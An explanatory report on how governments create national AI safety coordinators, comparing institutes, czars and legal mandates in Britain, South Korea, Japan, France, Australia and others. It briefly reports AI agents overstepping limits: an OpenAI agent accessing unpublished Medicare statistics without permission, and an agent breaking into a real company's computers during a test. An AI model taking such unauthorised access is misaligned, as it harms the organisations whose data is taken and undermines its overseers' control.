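# National AI safety coordinators: how governments create them, how the role spreads, and what keeps its mandate alive

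## What is a national AI safety coordinator?

A national AI safety coordinator is a body or official that a government has named to lead or coordinate its work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments began to create such roles in 2023. Some chose a technical institute that tests AI models, some a taskforce close to the head of government, some a single official whom the press calls an AI "czar", and some an authority with legal duties. The term is an analyst's label for all of these and has no legal meaning.

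Events in Britain in late 2026 illustrate why a government might want a coordinator. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for measuring how well a model can hack. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had no planted way in, so a model had to find its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These figures come from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, which also reported that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

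The testers used the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer can get from it. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI had already released the model about two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards. Days before the institute published the result, an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits.

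No single ministry can deal with a result like this alone. A technology or industry ministry deals with the developer, defence and intelligence agencies know what a hostile state might do with such a model, a health ministry is responsible for hospital networks that an attacker could enter, and a justice ministry prosecutes attackers. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* described a similar division in the UK government in 2023. The science department led on AI policy, the Cabinet Office had an interest in national security and the Foreign Office in negotiations, and the defence ministry and the health service each had their own AI work. The US government divides the subject at least as finely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber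 Director.

A coordinator's job in such a situation is to gather evidence, advise the head of government, speak for the country abroad and convene the ministries and companies that have to act. The British institute clearly did the first two. It ran the tests and sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a letter dated 29 November 2026 on the growing risks. Burnham read two passages of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, in an exchange that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). For the third, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting and share its expertise with other countries.

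The British institute coordinates by leading the technical work, and does much less to bring ministries together, a job that stayed with others. Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to commission a review of every department's cyber defences. The security minister was responsible for an earlier programme of the same kind, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. It is hard to judge from outside how far the institute changed the government's course. Burnham told the committee that his intervention came from the institute's advice, but he also named conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

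Three terms recur in accounts of these bodies. A **frontier model** is a highly capable general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. This wording follows the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. Under this definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer models can surpass it. **Model evaluation** means testing a model across a set of tasks to learn how it behaves and what it can do, particularly where misuse could cause grave harm, as in hacking or biology. Zero Energy is one such test. These evaluations show the least a model can do, since it might do more with better instructions or more time. **Policy diffusion** occurs when one government's choice changes the probability that another makes the same choice, as may have happened when several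 governments founded AI institutes within a year of the British one.

### Four forms, and how each differs from a regulator

A regulator has legal power to make or enforce binding rules and to penalise those who break them. Most coordinators have no such power, though the reasons depend on the form the role takes.

The best-studied form of national AI safety coordinator is the AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The term includes bodies with other official names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. *The global AI safety institute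 network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) likewise states that institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". Such an institute can report that a model is dangerous but cannot order the developer to withdraw it.

A central unit or taskforce works close to the head of government and includes officials who already run parts of the state. One example is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the term he has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend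 what the government's responsibilities should be. The taskforce differs from a regulator, even though a regulator is among its members. The trade commission's chairman can enforce the law through his own agency, but his membership does not give the taskforce that power.

The Force is only partly a national AI safety coordinator, because its remit combines work on risk with Trump's stated aim that America should continue to lead the world in AI.

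A personal coordinator is a single official whose influence depends heavily on the confidence of the head of government. David Sacks, an investor, became the first American AI czar after Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks would advise the administration on AI and cryptocurrency policy. His successor, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and also heads the Force, so the two forms can overlap. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) describes the title as informal. A czar can broker agreements and carry the president's wishes to departments and companies, but the title gives no power to fine anyone. Any authority Clayton has over the intelligence agencies comes from his post as director of national intelligence.

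The legally designated authority is the form closest to a regulator, and it may be one. The European Union's AI Office, whose clearest counterparts elsewhere are national bodies, acts as a regulator when it enforces the EU's AI Act. It also does a coordinator's work by evaluating general-purpose models and representing the EU among the testing institutes. The Centre for Future Generations doubted that one organisation could do both well, since companies may be slower to trust a tester that can also punish them. It based this doubt on an office only a few months old, so it was making a reasonable prediction rather than reporting an established result.

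### The five parts of a mandate

A coordinator's mandate is what it is both assigned and able to do. Bodies with the same name can have very different mandates, and a body can keep its name after losing most of its mandate, so it helps to break a mandate into parts that an outsider can check.

| Part | What it covers | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The subjects and tasks in the role's charge | The founding text: a statute, decree or ministerial statement |
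| Authority | Whom the role can instruct, and who must consult it | A written duty to obey, answer or consult it |
| Access | The models and information it can obtain | Agreements with developers; which version of a model it tests, and when |
| Resources | Money and people | Annual budget and number of staff |
| Standing | Closeness to those who decide | To whom its head reports, and who receives its advice |

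The British AI Security Institute shows some of these signs more strongly than others. Its remit is fairly clear. On its website, it describes its work as researching the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. But a website is weaker evidence than a founding text, because staff can rewrite it without a decision by ministers.

The institute's authority appears slight. In his November 2026 announcement, the Prime Minister asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. He turned to the Cabinet Secretary for action across departments. The wording suggests that the institute cannot give orders to companies or departments, which fits what Araujo and colleagues found two years earlier.

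The institute seems to have good access to AI models. OpenAI has said that the testers had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and they ran it without the safeguards that apply to customers. But the Centre for Future Generations described a British system that relied on voluntary commitments, which means companies can withhold access. Evaluators who are given access may also not be free to publish what they find. Byrne complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic, another leading developer, had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

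In October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Such a total is hard to interpret without knowing how many years it covers, so annual figures are more useful. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

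A coordinator's standing is the hardest part of the role to judge, because formal rank and practical influence can differ. The institute is a directorate inside a government department, so its staff rank some way below the Prime Minister. Yet Burnham received a letter from the institute on a Sunday, quoted the letter in Parliament on the Monday and had his office publish it that afternoon. The American czar is in almost the opposite position. He has the president's personal backing, but it is unclear what he may do, and KUNR reported that it was unclear what Clayton's appointment meant for the AI industry.

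### Borderline cases

The definition has three conditions: a government has named the body, it has charged it with leading or coordinating work, and that work concerns the risks of advanced AI. Many public bodies do some work involving AI but meet only one or two of these conditions.

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, as it stood in 2023, was an ethics body and not a national AI safety coordinator. It issued guidance on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system is safe, fair and transparent, but this guidance didn't deal mainly with the most advanced models. The Institute for Government listed the guidance as one initiative among many, alongside those of the financial, competition and data protection regulators, and the centre was not in charge of the others' work.

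The Office for AI, a promotion office in the British science department, comes closer. The government set it up to carry out a 2018 agreement with the AI industry, and by 2023 it oversaw the national AI strategy and encouraged "safe and innovative use" of the technology. This work was coordination and included safety, but the government had given the study of risks from the newest models to a separate Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of today's institute. The taskforce therefore counts as the coordinator rather than the Office for AI, though a single ministerial decision to merge their duties would have changed that.

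The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a general measurement and standards agency, and AI is one of its many subjects. When the United States founded its AI Safety Institute, it placed the institute inside NIST and funded it through NIST's budget. The institute meets all three conditions, but NIST as a whole does not. Anyone who counts NIST's whole staff or budget as American spending on AI safety will greatly overstate it.

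An organisation's name does not reliably show whether it is a national AI safety coordinator. China has an AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found relatively little government involvement in it. The Pentagon's digital and AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that its existing programmes would continue uninterrupted. The office promotes military use of AI, and the new name does not make it a safety coordinator. The renaming follows a September 2026 executive order under which "super intelligence" has, for now, the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

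International texts do not settle the question either. The Bletchley Declaration describes the risks of frontier AI without defining a national body to deal with them. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments agreed to build a network of institutes "to promote the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". The Centre for Future Generations observed that each member had to interpret for itself what this meant and how its institute should function. Specialists therefore disagree about which bodies count. Araujo and colleagues counted the EU, with its AI Office, among seven jurisdictions with "AISI-like institutions", while the Centre for Future Generations, writing at almost the same time, argued that the office was not an AI safety institute.

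## How do governments create the role, and what powers does it get?

A government creates a national AI safety coordinator through a designation, the formal act that gives the role to a body or a person. The government chooses a host organisation, legal instrument, written remit, leader, budget and reporting line. It rarely settles all of these at once. Often a minister announces the role and officials work out the rest over the following months.

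### Australia's institute, step by step

The Australian AI Safety Institute is a useful example because much of the process of creating it is public. After a freedom of information request, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released the briefing that officials wrote for their minister before the announcement.

The Australian government chose the Department of Industry, Science and Resources to host the institute. According to the briefing, parts of the institute were already in place, including early work on monitoring risks and harms and on international engagement. Using an existing host saves time, and Singapore also repurposed an existing body, as Araujo and colleagues reported. But a new unit has to work within its host's priorities. The recruitment notice for the institute's head, *General Manager AI Safety Institute SES Band 1*, describes the department's purpose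 as largely to help Australian industry grow.

Australia's instrument was an announcement by Tim Ayres, the industry minister, in November 2025, during the country's AI Week. Officials had timed it to coincide with an industry group's event at the National Press Club. Their plan for the following months covered basics such as organisational design, recruitment and testing equipment.

The institute's remit was broad at first and then appeared to narrow. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the institute would monitor AI risks, advise on changes to legislation and ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* pointed out that the government had promised the institute the "capability" to ensure compliance but had not explained what that meant. Six months later, ABC News (2026) described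 a body that would monitor, test and share information but was not an independent regulator.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 included A$29.9 million for the institute, according to CommBank's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025). The first head, the philosopher Kate Conroy, started in May 2026. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* reported that she also kept her position as the air force's lead on responsible AI. The department told ABC News that she was "general manager, AI governance" and that her team was still "working to establish" the institute.

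Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised the job at Band 1, the lowest of three grades in the country's senior executive service, and placed the institute in its Technology and Digital Policy Division, according to the department's *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing AI Safety Institute*. Advice from the institute would therefore normally pass through more senior officials before it reached the minister. The Australian newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* concluded that the institute had "no real powers" and a fairly modest budget for an enormous task.

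### Legal instruments, and who can undo them

Governments use four main instruments to create the role. They differ in who can reverse them and how long that takes.

An **announcement** is the fastest way to create the role. A minister or head of government can make one in a day, and the same person or a successor can replace it just as quickly. The British government, for instance, gave its testing body three names between April and November 2023. An announcement has no legal force of its own, so the role depends on later decisions about staff and money.

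After the announcement, the minister creates the organisation by **ministerial decision**, using existing powers to assign staff and spend from the department's budget. The minister or a successor can reverse the decision without asking parliament, though closing the unit might take weeks or months because of staff contracts and the department's commitments to others. The American institute began in a similar way. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described it as established temporarily within its host agency, and called for the administration to work with Congress to continue its work.

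A **decree** is a legal text that a president or government issues without a parliamentary vote. It is more durable than an announcement because it remains in force when ministers change, but whoever can issue it can usually amend or repeal it with another decree, sometimes with immediate effect. In South Korea, a presidential decree of 4 September 2025 reorganised the president's AI committee and took effect that day. The French government used a decree of the same date to change its advisory council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, which says its original decree dated from December 2017.

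Passing or repealing a **statute** requires a vote in parliament, which normally takes months, and longer if the government lacks a majority. South Korea's parliament wrote the reorganised committee into law, as MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved* reported, but the amended act dates from 20 January 2026, more than four months after the decree. If a statute lets a minister choose which body does the work, the minister can move the work elsewhere without a vote. A statute may also not protect a role in practice, because a government can cut the budget or leave the top job vacant.

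### Where power comes from when the law gives none

A coordinator that cannot give orders has to rely on others needing its help or on being close to people who can give orders.

A voluntary testing agreement gives an institute access to a developer's models, often before release. The developer gets an independent check and perhaps some goodwill from the government. But the developer still decides what to share and when, as an incident in Australia illustrates. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed unpublished statistics at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, without permission. The company noticed in August and waited until 10 September to tell the government, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they could currently choose whether to report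 such incidents, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, which drew on a Reuters story.

Scarce technical staff are another source of power. Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies compete to hire them. If an institute employs them, ministries without their own experts have to rely on it. Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, told Information Age that the Australian institute needed a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who could attract talent and negotiate with companies for access. His colleague Alexander Saeri said it would also need money for computing resources. A small team can quickly lose much of its expertise, and the power that comes with it, when a few people resign.

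A coordinator gains influence over other departments by having a place in the committees and secretariats that prepare decisions for ministers. There it can comment on proposals before ministers approve them and raise a problem with several departments at once. It does not need its own power over companies, because it can persuade a minister who has that power to act.

Influence with the head of government can matter more than any of these, as Andy Burnham's use of the British institute's letter showed. But this influence depends on one person. A new leader may have other advisers, and even a sympathetic one has limited time.

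### South Korea: a statute for bodies that already existed

South Korea has the firmest legal basis of the four countries compared here. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which merged 19 bills, in December 2024, according to the OECD (2026). The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 1 combines two aims: "to protect human rights and dignity" and "strengthening national competitiveness". Both quotations come from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

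Article 12 of the act covers the AI Safety Institute. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the act calls on the science minister to "establish, designate, or operate" several bodies, including an institute "to research and analyze AI safety-related risks". The government had already opened the institute in November 2024, a month before parliament voted, and the law gave it a firmer basis.

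The act's powers over companies appear in other articles. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists companies' safety duties in Article 32, fact-finding investigations in Article 40 and administrative fines in Article 43. It also names the Ministry of Science and ICT as the ministry in charge of the law. This suggests that the ministry enforces the act while the institute supplies technical knowledge. An institute official who found a dangerous fault in a model would need someone else to decide whether to investigate the company.

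The coordination of ministries belongs to the presidential committee in Article 7. The president chairs it, and most of its members come from the private sector, as the law firm Shin & Kim explained. It also predates the law, having started in September 2024. During his election campaign, President Lee Jae-myung promised to strengthen the committee and lead AI policy himself. The decree of September 2025 followed from this promise. Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025) compared the committee before and after:

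- It went from 45 members to 50 and from one vice-chair to three, and the vice-chair from the private sector became a full-time post.
- The ministers of defence, health, environment, labour and small business joined it.
- It gained the tasks of setting a long-term national strategy, settling differences between ministries and checking whether they carry out agreed policies.

The last of these tasks, checking progress, matters most for coordination because the committee can use it to embarrass a ministry in front of the president, rather than depend on ministries to remember its advice. However, the committee covers all of AI policy, including data centres and investment, so safety gets only part of its attention.

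### Japan: a headquarters of ministers

Japan separated technical work from political coordination. The government established its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, according to Araujo and colleagues. They described the institute's work on standards as light-touch and listed connecting government, industry and society as a core function of such institutes. That function involves coordinating experts and companies more than ministries.

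Japan's AI Promotion Act of June 2025 created a second body for the ministries. The Cabinet Office wrote in its official outline that a new law was needed because Japan was lagging behind in developing and using AI and many citizens were worried about the technology. The law's full text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), sets up an Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters under the Cabinet. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and all other ministers are members. Article 20 makes it responsible for drafting a national AI plan and for "carrying out overall coordination".

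The headquarters' main power, under Article 25, is to ask public bodies to "submit materials, express opinions, give explanations and provide other necessary cooperation". This covers ministries, local governments and various public corporations. If the headquarters finds it "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else, which would include an AI company. Article 7 requires businesses using AI to cooperate with the government's measures, but the act contains no penalties for those that refuse.

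The headquarters can formally only make requests, but a ministry would probably find it hard to refuse one from a body that the Prime Minister chairs and its own minister sits on. A foreign developer has less reason to worry about displeasing the Prime Minister. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* called this arrangement a cooperative approach to governance and enforcement.

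The act never mentions the AI Safety Institute, so the body that tests models gets no statutory basis from it, unlike the headquarters. The act also focuses more on promotion than risk. Article 3 recognises that AI could assist crime, leak personal information and infringe copyright, but it does not single out the most advanced models or the dangers the institute was set up to study. The headquarters is best understood as a national AI coordinator that can take up safety when its members want to.

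### France: a personal post and a shared institute

France has had a national coordinator for AI since 2018, when it launched its national AI strategy. This is a personal post, and it is unclear what the holder can require of a ministry. According to the audit report hosted by Vie publique, the strategy's priorities were research, defence and security, better public services and the spread of AI through the economy, so the post is not mainly about safety.

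In the strategy's first phase, having a coordinator does not seem to have been enough to produce tight coordination. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that the strategy's management relied on a complicated interplay among many organisations. The state spent about €1.3 billion but monitored this money unevenly. The court did credit this phase with helping to build up French AI research. It also used the coordinator as a source, so the post had at least gathered information that others needed. The coordinator was not necessarily at fault, because even a capable official with so little authority over budgets would have struggled to keep track of them.

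The government created a separate body for safety, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), on 31 January 2025. According to LNE (2025), it brings together four existing organisations: the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation centre PEReN and LNE itself, a measurement and testing laboratory. LNE had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. France could therefore start with experienced people instead of competing with AI companies to recruit a new team.

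INESIA also has a strong position in government. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the enterprise directorate lead it jointly, InDiplomacy reported. The secretariat works under the Prime Minister and deals with threats that concern several ministries, which gives INESIA a route to the Prime Minister that the Australian institute lacks. INESIA's weakness is that it depends on its members, which have their own work and may make decisions for other reasons that affect what they can contribute.

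ANSSI's position in 2026 shows how this could happen. After a 15-year-old attacked the agency that issues French identity documents, the Prime Minister announced a reorganisation of the state's digital services. In the Assemblée nationale's *Cybersécurité*, the deputy Éric Bothorel said he was worried to learn that ANSSI would no longer help to secure public information systems. The digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, replied by listing several decisions, including one to create a national authority for digital affairs and AI. She didn't mention the national coordinator or INESIA, so it is unclear how the new authority will fit with them.

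### Australia after the Medicare breach

*National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, by Dudley-Nicholson, reports that when the Australian government announced its institute, the main promise was that a single organisation would coordinate the country's AI rules. But at the time, the finance department was preparing its own committee to oversee the government's use of AI, and the home affairs department was briefing technology suppliers on AI security.

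In July 2026 the government created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national standards. On 10 November, after the investigation into the Medicare breach, ministers proposed a statutory AI safety regulator. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that developers would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and disclose incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The institute would give the regulator technical expertise. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

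The proposal would strengthen the institute's position without giving it any formal power. At present the institute must persuade companies to share their models. Under the proposal, the regulator could fine a company that refused an evaluation. But the proposal is not yet law, and according to ČT24, the regulator would also carry out independent evaluations. The government would need to clarify which body does the testing.

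### The four mandates compared

| Part of the mandate | South Korea | Japan | France | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Institute: research on AI safety risks. Committee: all AI policy | Institute: evaluations and standards. Headquarters: AI promotion and the national plan | INESIA: evaluation and security. Coordinator: the national AI strategy | Monitoring, testing and advice |
| Authority | Committee settles differences between ministries and checks their progress | Headquarters may request cooperation but cannot impose penalties | Unclear for the coordinator; INESIA works through its members | None over companies |
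| Access | Unclear for the institute; the act provides for investigations | By request | Unclear | Depends on companies; the proposed law would require evaluations |
| Resources | Unclear | Headquarters uses the Cabinet Office; the institute's funding was unclear in 2024 | Staff of four existing organisations | A$29.9 million |
| Standing | President chairs the committee; the institute falls under the science minister | Prime Minister chairs the headquarters | INESIA has a lead body under the Prime Minister | Junior executive post in the industry department |

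In South Korea and Japan, the highest-ranking AI body covers safety as one subject among many, and the body devoted to safety ranks below it. A warning from the technical staff must therefore go up to people who are also responsible for making the country competitive in AI. France has gone furthest in placing a safety body near the top. Less is known about access to models than about any other part of the mandate, although an institute needs that access to test them.

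### One lead body or several?

A single lead body is probably better for testing frontier models and receiving incident reports, provided that sector regulators keep their own powers. This judgement rests on argument and a few examples. Comparative evidence on which arrangement makes people safer is lacking, and most of these bodies are too new to provide it.

The most obvious reason for a single lead is speed. When a model does something dangerous, a government may have only days to respond, and several agencies can spend that time working out who is responsible. A lead body also gives companies and other countries someone to contact. Alex Hawke, an Australian opposition spokesman, demanded "serious, coordinated national leadership" on AI when the government announced its institute. But having a clear contact doesn't ensure that companies will use it. In the Medicare case, Australia already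 had an institute, and OpenAI still waited weeks after discovering the breach to report it. A legal duty to report would have addressed that delay more directly than another reorganisation.

The scarcity of experts is another reason to create a central body. If five agencies each hire two people who understand frontier models, none may have enough to run a serious test. Araujo and colleagues similarly argued that advanced models change so quickly that governments benefit from a dedicated body to follow them, while sectoral agencies are better placed to deal with AI's wider effects. But a central institute may attract the people those agencies need. Secondments can reduce this problem, and organisations can also pool expertise without merging, as they do in INESIA.

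One argument for having several bodies is that sector regulators know their own fields. The knowledge needed is wide-ranging, since "high-impact" AI in South Korea's AI Basic Act includes systems used in energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, loan decisions and transport, and the act refers to existing laws in many of these areas. An AI institute is unlikely to know how a water treatment plant fails, though a water regulator probably couldn't test a general-purpose model. A fault in such a model could affect hospitals and power companies at the same time. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposed that the safety institute test systems in use and that ministries set the targets for their own sectors. This would use both kinds of knowledge, but it would work only if the ministries and the institute could agree on what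 to measure.

A single office may also be easier to abolish or to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it is supposed to watch. Araujo and colleagues noted critics' concern that institutes' close relations with industry, while productive, might affect their impartiality. Noetel wanted a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley, which could help with access but also increase this risk. It is harder for one company or minister to silence several bodies. But small teams in large departments can lose their staff without anyone outside noticing, while the closure of a well-known institute is likely to attract attention. Publishing test results and the terms of agreements with developers would help outsiders spot capture in either system.

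A stronger objection is that a lead body without powers merely adds a layer. The French strategy had a national coordinator and still suffered from complicated management and poor monitoring. If ministries can ignore the lead body, it adds a meeting to every decision and changes little else. A right to request information from every ministry, as in Japan, and a duty to check whether ministries do what they agreed to do, as in South Korea, would give it the means to coordinate without making it a full regulator. A deadline for ministries to answer in writing would strengthen both.

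## Which governments have created such bodies, and when?

By early December 2026, ten national governments and the European Union had each assigned a technical body to test advanced AI or study its risks. All of these bodies except India's had people at work. Kenya belongs to the International Network, the group of national testing bodies that governments launched in 2024, but has no known institute of its own.

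The table lists these bodies roughly in order of announcement. "Working" means the first sign that someone was doing the job, such as the appointment of a head. The table leaves out czars, taskforces and committees of ministers, even where they exist alongside an institute, as in Japan and the United States.

| Jurisdiction | Present name | Announced | Working | Host | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
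| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | April 2023 (taskforce); November 2023 (institute) | June 2023 | Science department | Announcement |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | November 2023 | February 2024 | NIST | Executive action |
| European Union | AI Office | January 2024 | May 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, then the AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | By February 2024 | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision |
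| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | April 2024 | November 2024 | Innovation department | Federal budget |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | June 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Designation of an existing centre |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | November 2024 | Science ministry | Announcement, then statute |
| France | INESIA | January 2025; a forerunner in July 2024 | By 2026 | Four existing organisations | Announcement |
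| India | AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Not by autumn 2026 | Electronics and IT ministry | Announcement |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | May 2026 | Industry department | Announcement |
| Germany | AISI Deutschland | June 2026 | August 2026 | Cyber security office and network regulator | National Security Council decision |
| Kenya | No known institute | An initiative in 2024 | No sign | Unclear | Unclear |

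Founding dates from 2023 and 2024 can differ by several months, depending on whether an analyst counts from the promise, the first appointment or the opening. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* dates the EU's AI Office to January 2024, when the European Commission announced it. The Centre for Future Generations counted from late May, when the office got its leadership. Digital Watch also lists Canada among the governments that followed Britain within months, but dates the Canadian institute to November 2024. Both accounts are defensible, because the Canadian government had promised the money that April.

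### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain created the first such body, a taskforce, in April 2023. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the taskforce published a progress report 81 days after naming its leadership, and had by then hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also obtained promises of early access to new models from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. So when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, it already had a working team it could relaunch as an institute.

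The United States announced its own institute the same month. It grew more slowly and had around a dozen staff in autumn 2024. Japan, which had led the G7's talks on AI governance (the Hiroshima Process) in 2023, followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues judged that the British preparations for Bletchley had heavily influenced all three.

The EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021, two years before the British taskforce. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the Commission added the duties of a safety institute to the role already planned for the AI Office only when governments announced the International Network.

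At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten national governments and the EU agreed to support AI safety institutes and build a network between them. Five of the signatories (Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea) had published little detail about an institute of their own. South Korea and Canada opened theirs six months after the summit. Australia announced one after eighteen months, and Germany decided on one after more than two years.

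Around the time of the Seoul summit, Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute. It had founded the centre in June 2022, before the British taskforce existed, with a grant of S$50 million. The centre works on testing, the design of safer models and ways to tell where AI-generated content comes from. By 2026 it was publishing advice on testing complete AI systems rather than only the models inside them.

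Canada built a new institute but relied on existing organisations for much of its research. The innovation department runs the institute with the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research institute that supports projects led by outside scientists. Its budget of C$50 million over five years is modest but more secure than the American institute's yearly funding. In July 2026 the Canadian and South Korean institutes agreed to exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026).

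### The later adopters

India announced its institute in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, where the hosts gave safety less prominence than at Bletchley or Seoul. Under the planned "hub and spokes" design, the electronics and IT ministry would be the hub, and companies and research institutions across the country would be the spokes. This could bring in expertise the ministry lacks, but the hub needs a director, and the ministry did not advertise for one until May 2026.

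In September 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* argued that India still had no body dedicated solely to testing the models released to its users. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, had also described the institute and a separate AI Governance Group as bodies the government was still establishing.

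Australia had belonged to the International Network for about a year before it announced an institute. Germany also took part in international work first. Its cyber security office, the BSI, attended a meeting on AI standards in Seoul in December 2025, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided to found an institute. At that time, the government had been trying to learn about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found software flaws unnoticed for decades, but at first could not get access to it.

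Germany began with what officials call a virtual institute, staffed by two existing agencies. According to finanzen.at's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the BSI handles security, meaning protection against attacks and misuse, while the network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, handles safety, meaning unintended errors such as a medical AI missing a tumour. The division is hard to maintain in practice because an incident can be both an error and an attack, as when an AI agent broke into a real company's computers during a test shortly before the institute opened.

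The German institute's permanent form is undecided. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, discussed turning the institute into a limited company owned by the federal government, which could give it more freedom over pay. They also noted that interest groups want it clearly separated from the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur so that developers will trust it. For now, the institute depends on both agencies, and the Bundesnetzagentur is due to become Germany's main enforcer of the EU's AI Act.

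### The first wave, as it looked in 2024

An October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues shows what these bodies had in common at the start. It covered seven jurisdictions: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Several of the bodies did not have "AI safety institute" in their names, but the researchers included them because other analysts already grouped them together, some governments described them as safety institutes, and they acted as such in international meetings.

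Araujo and colleagues identified the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" among the seven. All three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Being part of government probably helped them get access to models, since a company that refused might face stricter rules later. Having no power to regulate spared them some political disputes and paperwork. They also benefited from hiring well-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano in the United States, who had pioneered a method of training AI models with human feedback.

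The three institutes' common origin in the Bletchley process helps explain these similarities. Their work still differed a good deal. All three planned to evaluate models, but only the British institute had published substantial results. The American institute had detailed plans. The Japanese institute had said it would not do its own research and development, and it intended to use tests built by others.

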